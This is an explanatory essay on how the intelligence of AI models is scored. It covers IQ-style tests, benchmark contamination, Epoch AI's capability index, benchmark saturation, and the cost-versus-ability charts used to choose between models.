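The Mensa Norway puzzles are online, so models may have been trained on them. Lott therefore wrote new questions and kept them offline, as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports. OpenAI's o1 had just solved 25 of the 35 public puzzles, and it kept a large lead over other models on the new ones, which was good evidence that memorised answers didn't explain its lead.

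It was weaker evidence about the level. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test but only 116 on the private one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. That 20-point gap is equivalent to nearly seven questions on the public test.

Scores on both tests have risen a great deal since. In spring 2026, xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro tied for first place on the public test at 145, as VentureBeat reported. In July, the Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the private test, the first models to pass 130 there. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 followed at 130. By late September, Claude Fable 5.1 and the version of GPT-6 Astra that works from pictures had perfect scores on the public test in each of their last seven runs.

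| Date | Model | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ChatGPT-4 | 85 | – |
| September 2024 | o1 | 121 (from 25 correct answers) | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| Spring 2026 | Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 145 (in September) | 136 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 151 | – |

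One model can have several scores. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives the model 150, while Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* gives 145 to the version that was given the pictures. The 150 may therefore belong to the version that was given descriptions.

Memorised answers would produce a gap between the public and private scores, but so would harder private questions. Mensa Norway's scoring table doesn't cover the new questions, so Lott had to decide how many correct answers deserve a 100. Shea makes the same kind of decision for his benchmarks. Giving both tests to a group of people could show which explanation is right. If they also scored 20 points lower on the private test, the scoring would explain the gap. Memorised answers would better explain o3's gap if people scored the same on both.

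### Three different scores of 136

By July 2026, three OpenAI models had each received an IQ of 136: o3 on TrackingAI's public test, GPT-5.5 on AI IQ and GPT-5.6 on TrackingAI's private test. If these scores were on the same scale, they would mean that OpenAI's models had made no progress in 15 months.

The IQ scores given for o3, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 measure different things. By Lott's formula, o3's score corresponds to about 30 correct answers on 35 published pattern puzzles. GPT-5.6's score comes from a different set of puzzles that models are unlikely to have seen. GPT-5.5's score is Shea's average across twelve benchmarks, only two of which consist of pattern puzzles. There is no rule for converting one of these scores into another.

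In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a score of 131 on AI IQ, while VentureBeat gave its TrackingAI score as 141. On the human scale, about 1 person in 52 scores at least 131, and about 1 in 320 scores at least 141. Neither figure is a mistake, but someone who saw only "IQ 131" or "IQ 141" could not tell which tests produced it.

### Whether a question measures the same thing in people and machines

TrackingAI has an advantage over AI IQ because its public test was made for people, and Mensa Norway scores people on it. But using the same questions isn't enough. The comparison also needs what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to:

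P(correct | ability, person) = P(correct | ability, machine)

Psychologists check for this when they compare, say, people who took a test in two languages. If a translator made one question easier by accident, speakers of that language will do better on it than equally able speakers of the other. A common way to write the requirement for a whole test is

score = *a* + *b* × ability + random error

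The starting level *a* and the slope *b* must be the same in both groups. Otherwise equal scores can come from unequal abilities. Contamination raises *a* for machines. A model that has memorized the answers to five Mensa puzzles it couldn't have solved gains 15 points by Lott's formula without getting any better at solving new puzzles.

A 2023 test of ChatGPT shows that a good human sample doesn't solve this problem. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes how a psychologist gave the chatbot five verbal parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a leading professional IQ test whose makers had normed that edition on 2,450 people. ChatGPT scored a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.9% of people. Yet it couldn't work out the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, a riddle that hardly anyone with that score would miss.

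The vocabulary questions, which test the meanings of words such as "gadget", suggest why. People hear and read a limited amount of language, so someone who knows many unusual words has probably been good at learning from it. ChatGPT's training data included vast amounts of online text, in which most words appear many times along with explanations. Its large vocabulary is therefore much weaker evidence of its ability to reason, even though the questions and scoring were the same as for people.

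Mensa Norway arranges its puzzles from easy to hard for people, and the order holds roughly for machines too. NetEase reports that nearly every model solved the first ten, while only five models solved the last puzzle and only two solved number 33. Romero and colleagues argue more generally that people and AI systems both make more errors as difficulty rises, provided that researchers measure difficulty well, and they cite studies of addition, anagrams and long software tasks. These findings make a shared scale of difficulty plausible for many tasks, but they don't establish invariance, because two groups can find the same questions hard and still differ in how often equally able members get them right.

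### Words in place of pictures

Describing a visual puzzle in words changes what it tests. A person looking at the grid has to decide which features matter. Whoever writes "a black square in the upper left corner" has already made some of those decisions for the model by choosing to mention colour, shape and position. That could make the puzzle easier for a model than for a person who sees the drawing.

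A model with poor vision can fail a test shown as pictures even if it could do the reasoning. In the 2025 results that Voronoi reports, the picture-reading version of GPT-4o scored 63, about what random guessing gives. The score shows that GPT-4o couldn't do the test, but not whether it failed at seeing or at reasoning.

The picture version is fairer for comparing models with people, because people get pictures. The objection that TrackingAI gave models descriptions instead has become much weaker as their vision has improved. GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the private test with either descriptions or pictures, and GPT-6 Astra got its perfect score from pictures. The objection still applies to the timeline, because the early scores used to show models' progress came from descriptions.

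The time limit is harder to match. A person has about 43 seconds per puzzle. Giving a model 43 seconds would mostly test the speed of the computers running it.

### How much a pattern test leaves out

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a 25-minute pattern test can stand in for a longer one. Using a short test this way for a model needs separate evidence. ETtoday cautions that a high IQ score doesn't cover factual accuracy, tool use or long-term planning.

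Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both solved all 35 puzzles and scored 151, so a programmer can't tell from those scores that Claude has a higher software score from Epoch AI.

TrackingAI compares models with people on one narrow skill. AI IQ covers many skills, but it uses tests that few ordinary people could attempt, so it offers hardly any comparison with people.

### A scale built from people's results

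Romero and colleagues try to get both. They start from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. ADeLe rates how difficult a question is on each of 18 kinds of demand, from level 0 to level 5 or higher. Eleven of these demands are abilities, such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds. Five are fields of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual a task is and how long it takes. A language model assigns the levels by following written rubrics.

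A question can be easy on one dimension and hard on another. For example, it might require expert chemistry but only simple arithmetic. Testers can describe an AI model with a profile of the level it can handle on each dimension, instead of an average.

The original ADeLe levels were meant to correspond roughly to powers of ten. Moving up one level should mean that a tenth as many people can answer. But nobody had checked this against people's results, and that is the gap the calibration paper tries to fill. If *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, its level is

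*L* = −log_B(*p*)

where the base *B* is the factor by which success should fall at each level. With a base of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2.

The method has four main steps:

1. Collect questions with known human success rates. The researchers used five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and left out any question that needed a picture.
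2. Have a language model rate each question on the ADeLe dimensions.
3. Estimate what share of the whole world's population would answer each question correctly.
4. For each dimension, take the questions on which it is the main difficulty, and find the base that best links the rated levels to the estimated success rates.

Step 3 is necessary because none of the five sources sampled the whole world's population. PISA tests 15-year-olds. UK Biobank, a British health study, gave a timed reasoning test to 168,415 people from a group aged 40 to 69. ICAR is a free collection of reasoning tests, and about three-quarters of the nearly 97,000 people in its main sample lived in the United States. The smallest source sampled 189 American and British residents.

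The researchers used language models to estimate, from such groups' results, how people worldwide would do. For example, one PISA question gives a formula for a man's walking pace and asks for his speed, and 19% of the students got it right. The researchers gave the language model the question, that success rate and a description of the students, and asked what percentage of randomly chosen people worldwide would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health. If the model answered 8% (an invented figure), the question's level with a base of 10 would rise from 0.72 to 1.10.

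### How well the language models guess

The researchers tested this step on cases where they knew the right answer. They gave five language models the results of a subgroup, such as younger people or people from one country, and asked for the full sample's success rate.

On the ICAR questions, the language models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. That is smaller than the average error of about 7 points from assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup.

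On TIMSS, which covers schoolchildren in dozens of countries, the language models' estimates were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' own unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so on that measure the language models made the estimates worse. The researchers also report that the error grew with cultural distance, a serious weakness in a method for estimating how the whole world would do.

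Generalizing from a subgroup to a sample that includes it is also easier than generalizing from students or volunteers to all of humanity, for which nobody has the true figures. Companies train language models largely on text from people who write online, so the models may be least accurate about the people the tests missed.

The calibrated bases turned out to be far from equal. The last column applies the formula to a question at level 2:

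| Dimension | Base | People who would succeed at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long a task takes) | 32 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 1 in 290 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | about 1 in 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 1 in 26 |
| Comprehension, spatial reasoning | about 1 | nearly everyone |

A base near 1 means that questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. In social reasoning, higher-rated questions even seemed easier, probably because the data included few hard examples. A level was meant to represent the same rarity on every dimension, but on the original scales it doesn't. The researchers propose using the separate bases to compare dimensions, and moving some levels or writing harder questions in later versions. With the bases applied, current AI models score higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other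 dimensions.

"The world's population" is also a different comparison group from the one used to set IQ scores. It includes babies and people with dementia, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model can reach "human level" more easily than it could against healthy, educated adults. A rarity of 1 in 100 on their scale is therefore not equivalent to an IQ of 135.

Even so, this is a better foundation than Shea's. It uses people's actual success rates, and other researchers can measure its errors and replace a bad estimate without redrawing everything by hand. Shea could apply the ADeLe ratings to the questions in his own benchmarks, compare the results with his curves, and start by examining any curve where the two disagreed badly.

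### What would justify the human label

The most direct evidence would come from giving a representative sample of adults the same tasks as the models, with the same material, tools, number of attempts, and scoring rules.

The sample would have to be large. The Wechsler sample had 2,450 people, and only about 20 people in a group that size would be expected to score 136 or more. No volunteer could finish all twelve benchmarks, but each could take a small selection that overlapped with other volunteers', and statisticians could use the shared questions to put everyone on one scale.

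The researchers would then have to check for invariance. They could match people and models with similar total scores and look for questions on which one group did much better than the other. They could drop a few such questions, but if most questions showed that gap, a shared score would have little meaning, however many people had taken the test.

Most people in a general sample would score zero on tests of research mathematics or professional programming. Specialists are the sensible comparison for these tests, and anyone reporting the result should name the group. "Does better than 70% of working software developers" would be a clear and useful finding, but it isn't an IQ.

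The ARC puzzles are the obvious place to start, since ordinary people can do them and researchers have already tested more than 2,000 people on them. With the full distribution of their scores, Shea could replace his hand-drawn curves for the two ARC tests with curves based on human results. The two tests together made up a quarter of the launch score.

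## Who decides how hard a test is, and what happens when models max it out?

Results from ordinary people could determine the calibration curves for the ARC puzzles, but the difficulty of the other tests has to be set another way. Shea sets it by hand when he draws each benchmark's curve. Epoch AI describes the difficulty values in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as "inferred statistically from overlapping model results (not set by hand)".

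### How the ECI works out difficulty

The ECI borrows item response theory, a set of methods that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI connects them with one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point.

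Epoch AI's own example compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ability of 150, the ARC-AGI calculation is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 0.72

| Ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
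| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

(The slopes are rounded, so a reader who checks the 25% will get 24%.)

A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but models soon outgrow it. At the recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in less than a year, and on WeirdML in about two and a half years.

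Difficulty can be worked out from results alone. For example, suppose a model scores 50% on X and 27% on Y, two invented benchmarks that each have a slope of 0.1. By the formula, its ability equals X's difficulty and is 10 points below Y's, so Y is 10 points harder. If a second model has taken only X and scored 73%, and a third has taken only Y and scored 50%, each is 10 points above X's difficulty. The two models therefore have the same ability, even though they have no test in common and their raw scores differ by 23 percentage points.

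Real results are noisier, and nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together, looking for the values that best fit the whole table of scores. It uses no information about a model's developer, release date or computing power. This gives each model a range of plausible abilities. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range as the ECI, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold.

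### Two anchors and a margin of error

As with Elo scores, the data can't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers look like IQs but aren't based on human performance. The anchor models have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

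The table puts AI IQ's launch estimates beside the scores that Epoch AI had calculated by September 2026.

| Model | AI IQ | ECI | 90% interval for the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 136 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 132 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 131 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 131 | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 129 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 107 | 136.8 | 127.5–139.4 |
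| GPT-4-turbo (2023) | 75 | 126.0 | 120.9–127.4 |

The two methods agree well on the broad order, which is a point in Shea's favour. They differ only among the models just behind GPT-5.5, where the ECI puts GPT-5.4 ahead of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ECI's intervals for all five leaders overlap. This doesn't prove that the models are equal, but it does mean that a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. AI IQ's chart doesn't show this uncertainty, because its scores have no intervals.

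Newer models have since moved the top of the scale higher, to GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September.

### What hand-setting gains and loses

Shea's method is simpler. A reader can follow a line on a chart from a raw score to an implied IQ without knowing statistics, and a model with a full set of results keeps its score until Shea changes something. ECI scores can shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds new results, even for models that nobody has retested.

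Because Shea sets difficulty by hand, he can also lower a test's ceiling the same day he reads that it has leaked. The ECI formula treats high scores as ability if a few models have memorised a benchmark's answers, and treats the benchmark as easy if most have. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that the ECI then overestimates their models. Some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the ECI may understate how far behind those models are.

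The drawback is that nobody else can check the result. Two statisticians with Epoch AI's data and formula should get almost the same scores, but two people drawing twelve curves each would probably get quite different ones. Shea could measure the difference by asking several people who know the benchmarks to draw their own curves, recalculating every composite with each set, and publishing the spread. That would give AI IQ a margin of error for the curves, the part of the method that most needs one.

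Epoch AI also makes choices in building the ECI, including the benchmarks, the shape of the curve and the anchors, and calls the work "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together". But it makes those choices once for all the benchmarks and publishes them, while Shea makes a separate judgment for each test.

### Is a point the same step everywhere?

A point must represent the same improvement at 80 as at 130 for the claim that AI gained "60 points in 30 months" to mean steady progress of two points a month.

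AI IQ and the ECI rank GPT-4-turbo, GPT-oss-20b and GPT-5.5 in the same order but differ on which gap is larger. On AI IQ, GPT-oss-20b is about halfway between the other two, 32 points above GPT-4-turbo and 29 below GPT-5.5. On the ECI, it is only a third of the way up, 11 points above GPT-4-turbo and 22 below GPT-5.5. Even at the top of its ECI interval, it would be about 40% of the way.

The number of points is also meaningless by itself, because indexes use different scales. The best ECI score rose by about 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The blogger datamager built another index using the principle that keeps scores comparable on the SAT, the American entrance exam, even though its questions change every year. On that index, the leading models gained nearly 1,900 points in three and a half years.

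Epoch AI says that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 on its scale, the ECI, should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. There is a strong argument that neither the ECI nor any other existing measure of AI capability can have equal steps in this sense.

The spacing of ECI scores comes from the S-shaped logistic curve in its formula. Epoch AI adopted the curve as part of "the simplest statistical framework possible", which is a sensible reason but not evidence that ability is spaced that way. Test designers also use an S-curve based on the normal distribution, which looks nearly identical in the middle. On the logistic curve, going from 90% to 99% takes a 9% larger gain in ability than going from 50% to 90%. On the normal curve, it takes an 18% smaller gain. Benchmark results could fit both curves about equally well, so which improvement counts as bigger depends on the curve the statistician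 chooses.

The ECI also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Real benchmarks are less regular. One might have many easy questions, a cluster of very hard ones and little in between, so that models stay near 60% for a long time and then rise quickly. If Epoch AI let each benchmark have any rising curve, the results could still rank models but could not determine the distances between them.

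METR, a research organisation, measures models in a natural unit, time. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean that the time horizon grows exponentially, by a factor of about seven each year.

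A minute on METR's scale doesn't always represent the same amount of ability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If every minute did represent the same amount, that one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5.

Defenders of these scales reasonably reply that most uses don't need exactly equal steps. Swapping one S-curve for another changes the finer distances between models but not the overall pattern. On any sensible scale, GPT-5.5 is much further from GPT-4-turbo than from GPT-5.4. Economists and psychologists also get useful results from scales whose steps are only roughly equal.

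That reply defends the claim that AI models improved enormously in 30 months, but not claims about speed, which depend on comparing one stretch of the scale with another. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year, by 40%, which looks like independent confirmation.

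The apparent acceleration could also come from the choice of tests. At about the same time, benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what the new "reasoning" models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) do best. An index that relies on such tests for its upper range will show those models gaining faster. METR's longer tasks also require many correct steps in a row, so its results could have the same distortion. The acceleration may still be real, but the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence for it.

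AI IQ is at least as exposed to this problem. Its launch tests were almost all mathematics, code, science and puzzles, and Shea chose them in 2026, when they separated that year's models well. A list chosen in 2023 might have given GPT-4-turbo a much better score and made the timeline less steep.

### When every test is full

A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation limits AI IQ scores, because no model can score above the average of the dimension ceilings.

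**The ceilings in this example are invented**, with lower ones for tests that are older or more likely to have leaked:

| Dimension | Invented ceilings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1 125, ARC-AGI-2 145 | 135 |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 155, Tier 4 165, AIME 120, ProofBench 160 | 150 |
| Programmatic | Terminal-Bench 2.0 145, SWE-bench Verified 120, SciCode 140 | 135 |
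| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam 150, CritPt 150, GPQA Diamond 120 | 140 |
| **Composite** | | **140** |

Test ceilings cause problems well before models reach 140. If five models had true levels from 130 to 170, and each was equally good in every area, a model's implied IQ on each test would be its true level or the test's ceiling, whichever is lower.

| True level | Composite | Gain over the model before |
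|---|---|---|
| 130 | 127.1 | – |
| 140 | 133.5 | 6.5 |
| 150 | 138.1 | 4.6 |
| 160 | 139.7 | 1.6 |
| 170 | 140.0 | 0.3 |

Each model is 10 points better than the one before, but the last two composites differ by only 0.3. If developers released these models six months apart, a timeline would falsely show AI progress slowing to a stop, and a bell curve would wrongly suggest that the top companies were converging.

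Raising the ceilings wouldn't help much, because two models with perfect scores would move up by the same amount and remain tied. Only harder tests can show which is better.

The ECI has no maximum, but it needs harder tests too. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.2 ECI points, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to more than 3. If Epoch AI relied on that test alone, a few faulty questions could move a top model by several points. The formula limits this by giving less weight to near-perfect scores, but the estimate becomes more uncertain. The 90% interval is about 3 points wide for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and more than 6 for Claude Fable 5. Some of the difference comes from Fable's greater distance from the anchors.

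Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. A model that maxed out nearly every benchmark would therefore get no ECI until someone wrote harder ones. Leaving a model out of a ranking is awkward, but less misleading than giving it a precise score.

Another option is ADeLe, the method that rates each question on 18 kinds of demand. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that a model's ADeLe scores don't change when testers add other models, and argues that the scales can't saturate because they describe the difficulty of questions instead of the percentage a model gets right. But any actual set of questions has a maximum difficulty. If the hardest questions are level 5, a model that answers them all could be at level 6 or level 9, and the testers would need harder questions to find out.

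### From 1% to 99.9% in four months

VentureBeat warned in May that models would eventually max out even AI IQ's hardest tests, naming ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam. Models maxed out the first two in less than four months. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.6% on a revised version of FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-5.5, the top model on Shea's launch chart, had solved 35.4% of Tier 4 in April.

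Models maxed out ARC-AGI-3 even faster. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for puzzle skill, and people can solve every game. When Connor Forsyth cited it against AI IQ in May, the top models scored about 1%. In OpenAI's table, two models from July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored 7.8% and 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

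Forsyth was still right that GPT-5.5, with an estimated IQ of 136, was failing at games that ordinary people could learn, and the model hasn't changed since. But within four months, that result showed that his example wasn't evidence of a lasting limit on AI.

GPT-6 Astra also has a much lower score on the same test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down, and 99.9% in a setup that also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize publishes both because the standard setup is the same for every company's model, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

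For AI IQ, someone would have to pick one setup. On an invented curve where 60% means an IQ of 120 and 100% means 150, Astra's implied IQ would be 122 or 150, depending on the setup. If the test counted for a tenth of the composite, the choice would move the composite by 2.8 points, more than the gap between second and fourth place on the launch chart.

The human comparison is unusually good for an AI benchmark. In the setup that keeps Astra's reasoning, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

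### The launch list six months on

Most of AI IQ's twelve launch tests are now much less able to separate the best models, or a major tester no longer uses them in their original form. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. The other changes in the last column come from the Artificial Analysis version history.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra's score | Dropped or replaced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | – |
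| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% (revised version) | – |
| AIME | – | January |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | February |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | September |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | September |
| SciCode | – | October |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% (with tools) | October |
| CritPt | – | October |

Artificial Analysis dropped the 2025 AIME from its Intelligence Index four months before Shea launched his site, which used AIME. It ran Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of the same 89 tasks, before moving to version 4.0. Only FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and ProofBench are missing from the table.

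A tester can also drop a benchmark for reasons other than saturation. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, but it also switched from Humanity's Last Exam, where models still had plenty of room to improve, to a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%.

The firm also moved towards tests whose questions or answers developers can't see. These made up 40% of the index in September, twice the earlier share, and 60% in October. Private tests deal with contamination more directly than Shea's lower ceilings do, because a model can't memorise material its developer never had.

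Revised tests cause a particular problem for hand-drawn curves. The new version of CritPt that Artificial Analysis uses has 40 questions. The firm started with 70 and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it would also get all 30 of the removed questions right, its score on the full set would be

(0.72 × 40 + 30) / 70 = 84%

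The same model scores 84% or 72%, depending on the version of the test. Shea would need a new curve for the shorter version, so he would have to judge its difficulty from scratch. A statistical method could link the two versions using the scores of models tested on both.

Changing the tests also changed the gaps between models on the Intelligence Index. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 within a few weeks, mostly because the October version used different tests. AI IQ's gap of at least 18 points between GPT-5.5 and the Chinese models could be just as sensitive to Shea's choice of tests.

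Artificial Analysis now uses a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. It estimates this index with item response theory, the method behind the ECI, so that it can compare models released years apart. The firm can therefore replace the tests in its Intelligence Index as often as it likes.

Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI progress, had used the Intelligence Index to plot the race between companies since 2023. The October version covered only the newest models, so in November Globaia switched to the ECI.

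AI IQ still uses one composite score both to rank current models and to track progress. Shea's main known change was the May 2026 revision, whose agentic dimension at least covers an area where tests have been getting harder. But it came more than three months before GPT-6 Astra's results, and every harder test he adds needs another hand-drawn curve and another ceiling. For future revisions, he could score a dozen models on both the old and new lists of tests and publish the differences, so visitors could see how much of a model's rise or fall came from the revision.

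## Does the score help anyone choose a model?

Whether a model is worth using depends on its price as well as its ability. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They usually charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). AI IQ combines the two prices into one figure, the effective cost, and plots it against IQ.

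### How effective cost works

The calculation takes the list price of a fixed bundle of tokens and multiplies it by a factor for how many tokens the model tends to use:

effective cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × usage multiplier

The multiplier is there because some models generate far more tokens than others to reach the same answer, and the customer pays for all of them. VentureBeat reported that the bundle was 2 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens at launch. By May 28, 2026, it was 1 million of each.

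GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. Before the multiplier, its two bundle prices are:

- Launch bundle: 2 × $10 + 1 × $50 = $70
- Later bundle: 1 × $10 + 1 × $50 = $60

The smaller bundle makes every model look cheaper, but by different proportions. Astra's price falls by 14%, while the price of a model priced at $10 for input and $20 for output would fall by 25%, from $40 to $30. Two models can therefore change places on the chart even if neither company changes its prices.

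List prices also leave out discounts. OpenAI charges 90% less for input it has recently processed and stored, which is common in long jobs. If 1.5 million of the 2 million input tokens qualified, the launch bundle would cost $56.50 instead of $70, ignoring a small surcharge for storing the text.

The multiplier is harder to get right than the bundle. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $4 and $20 per million tokens. Astra is therefore 2.5 times as expensive per token. How much more it costs to use depends on the work:

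| Test, both models at maximum effort | Astra's token use compared with Sol's | Astra's cost per task compared with Sol's |
|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index | About one-third | About the same |
| Intelligence Index | About 10% fewer output tokens | 75% higher |

(A 10% saving on tokens at 2.5 times the price would suggest a 125% increase. The actual bills also include input, which a count of output tokens leaves out.)

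If Sol's multiplier is 1, Astra's should be about 0.33 for coding and 0.9 for the broader set of tasks, but AI IQ's chart can use only one multiplier per model. A compromise of 0.6 would make Astra look 50% more expensive than Sol, which would overstate its relative cost for programming and understate it for work that resembles the Intelligence Index.

### Equal-preference curves

A buyer who knows each model's IQ and cost still has to decide how much extra ability is worth. To help with this, AI IQ's chart has equal-preference curves, which economists call indifference curves. All the points on one curve should be equally attractive, because each increase in cost comes with just enough extra IQ to make up for it. A model on a curve further towards high IQ and low cost is a better deal.

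VentureBeat's figures from the launch chart show how wide the range of prices was:

| Model | Estimated IQ | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 132 | Over $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 136 | Over $30 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.7 | 112–120 | About $1–5 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 107 | About $0.20 |

GPT-5.5 scores 29 points higher than GPT-oss-20b and costs about 150 times as much. That is a little over seven doublings in price, or about four IQ points per doubling. A buyer who would pay double for four more points should therefore find the two models equally attractive. One who would pay double for fewer points should prefer GPT-5.5, and one who would want more should prefer GPT-oss-20b.

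So buyers can't tell from the curves which model is the best value until they decide how much extra IQ is worth to them, and that varies from buyer to buyer. A company sorting millions of emails may gain nothing from a cleverer model once the sorting is accurate enough, while one looking for a fault that has shut down its website might pay 150 times as much.

GPT-5.5 had a higher IQ and a lower cost than Opus 4.7, so it was better at any sensible exchange rate between the two. But Opus had the highest EQ on the site, and Claude models have tended to do better at software than you'd expect from their overall scores. Either could be a good reason to buy Opus, even though it looks like the worse deal on the chart. The site also has a three-dimensional chart that adds EQ, which requires a second exchange rate, between IQ and EQ.

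### Hard jobs to expensive models, the rest to cheap ones

VentureBeat concluded from the prices that companies should send hard problems to expensive models and everything else to cheap ones. This practice, called routing, could save a lot of money. Suppose a company has 100 jobs, each the size of the launch bundle. GPT-5.5 would do them all for about $3,000. If a $3 model did 90 of them and GPT-5.5 did the other ten, the bill would be $570. If the cheap model failed on 18 of its 90 jobs and GPT-5.5 had to redo them, the total would be $1,110.

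If nobody notices the 18 failures, the company saves $2,430 but has 18 bad pieces of work in circulation. It can't tell from an IQ of 115 whether to expect two failures or 40.

Anthropic gives its customers similar advice, but by type of work instead of by score. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, it recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most tasks, the smaller Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday work, Haiku 5.5 for simple, high-volume jobs such as classification, and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but finds Opus 5.5 better at editing than the more expensive Fable 5.2.

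It can also be difficult to tell which jobs are hard for a model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, across a wide range of freelance projects, models did no worse on the ones that had taken people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A manager who assigns work by how hard it would be for an employee will send some of it to the wrong model.

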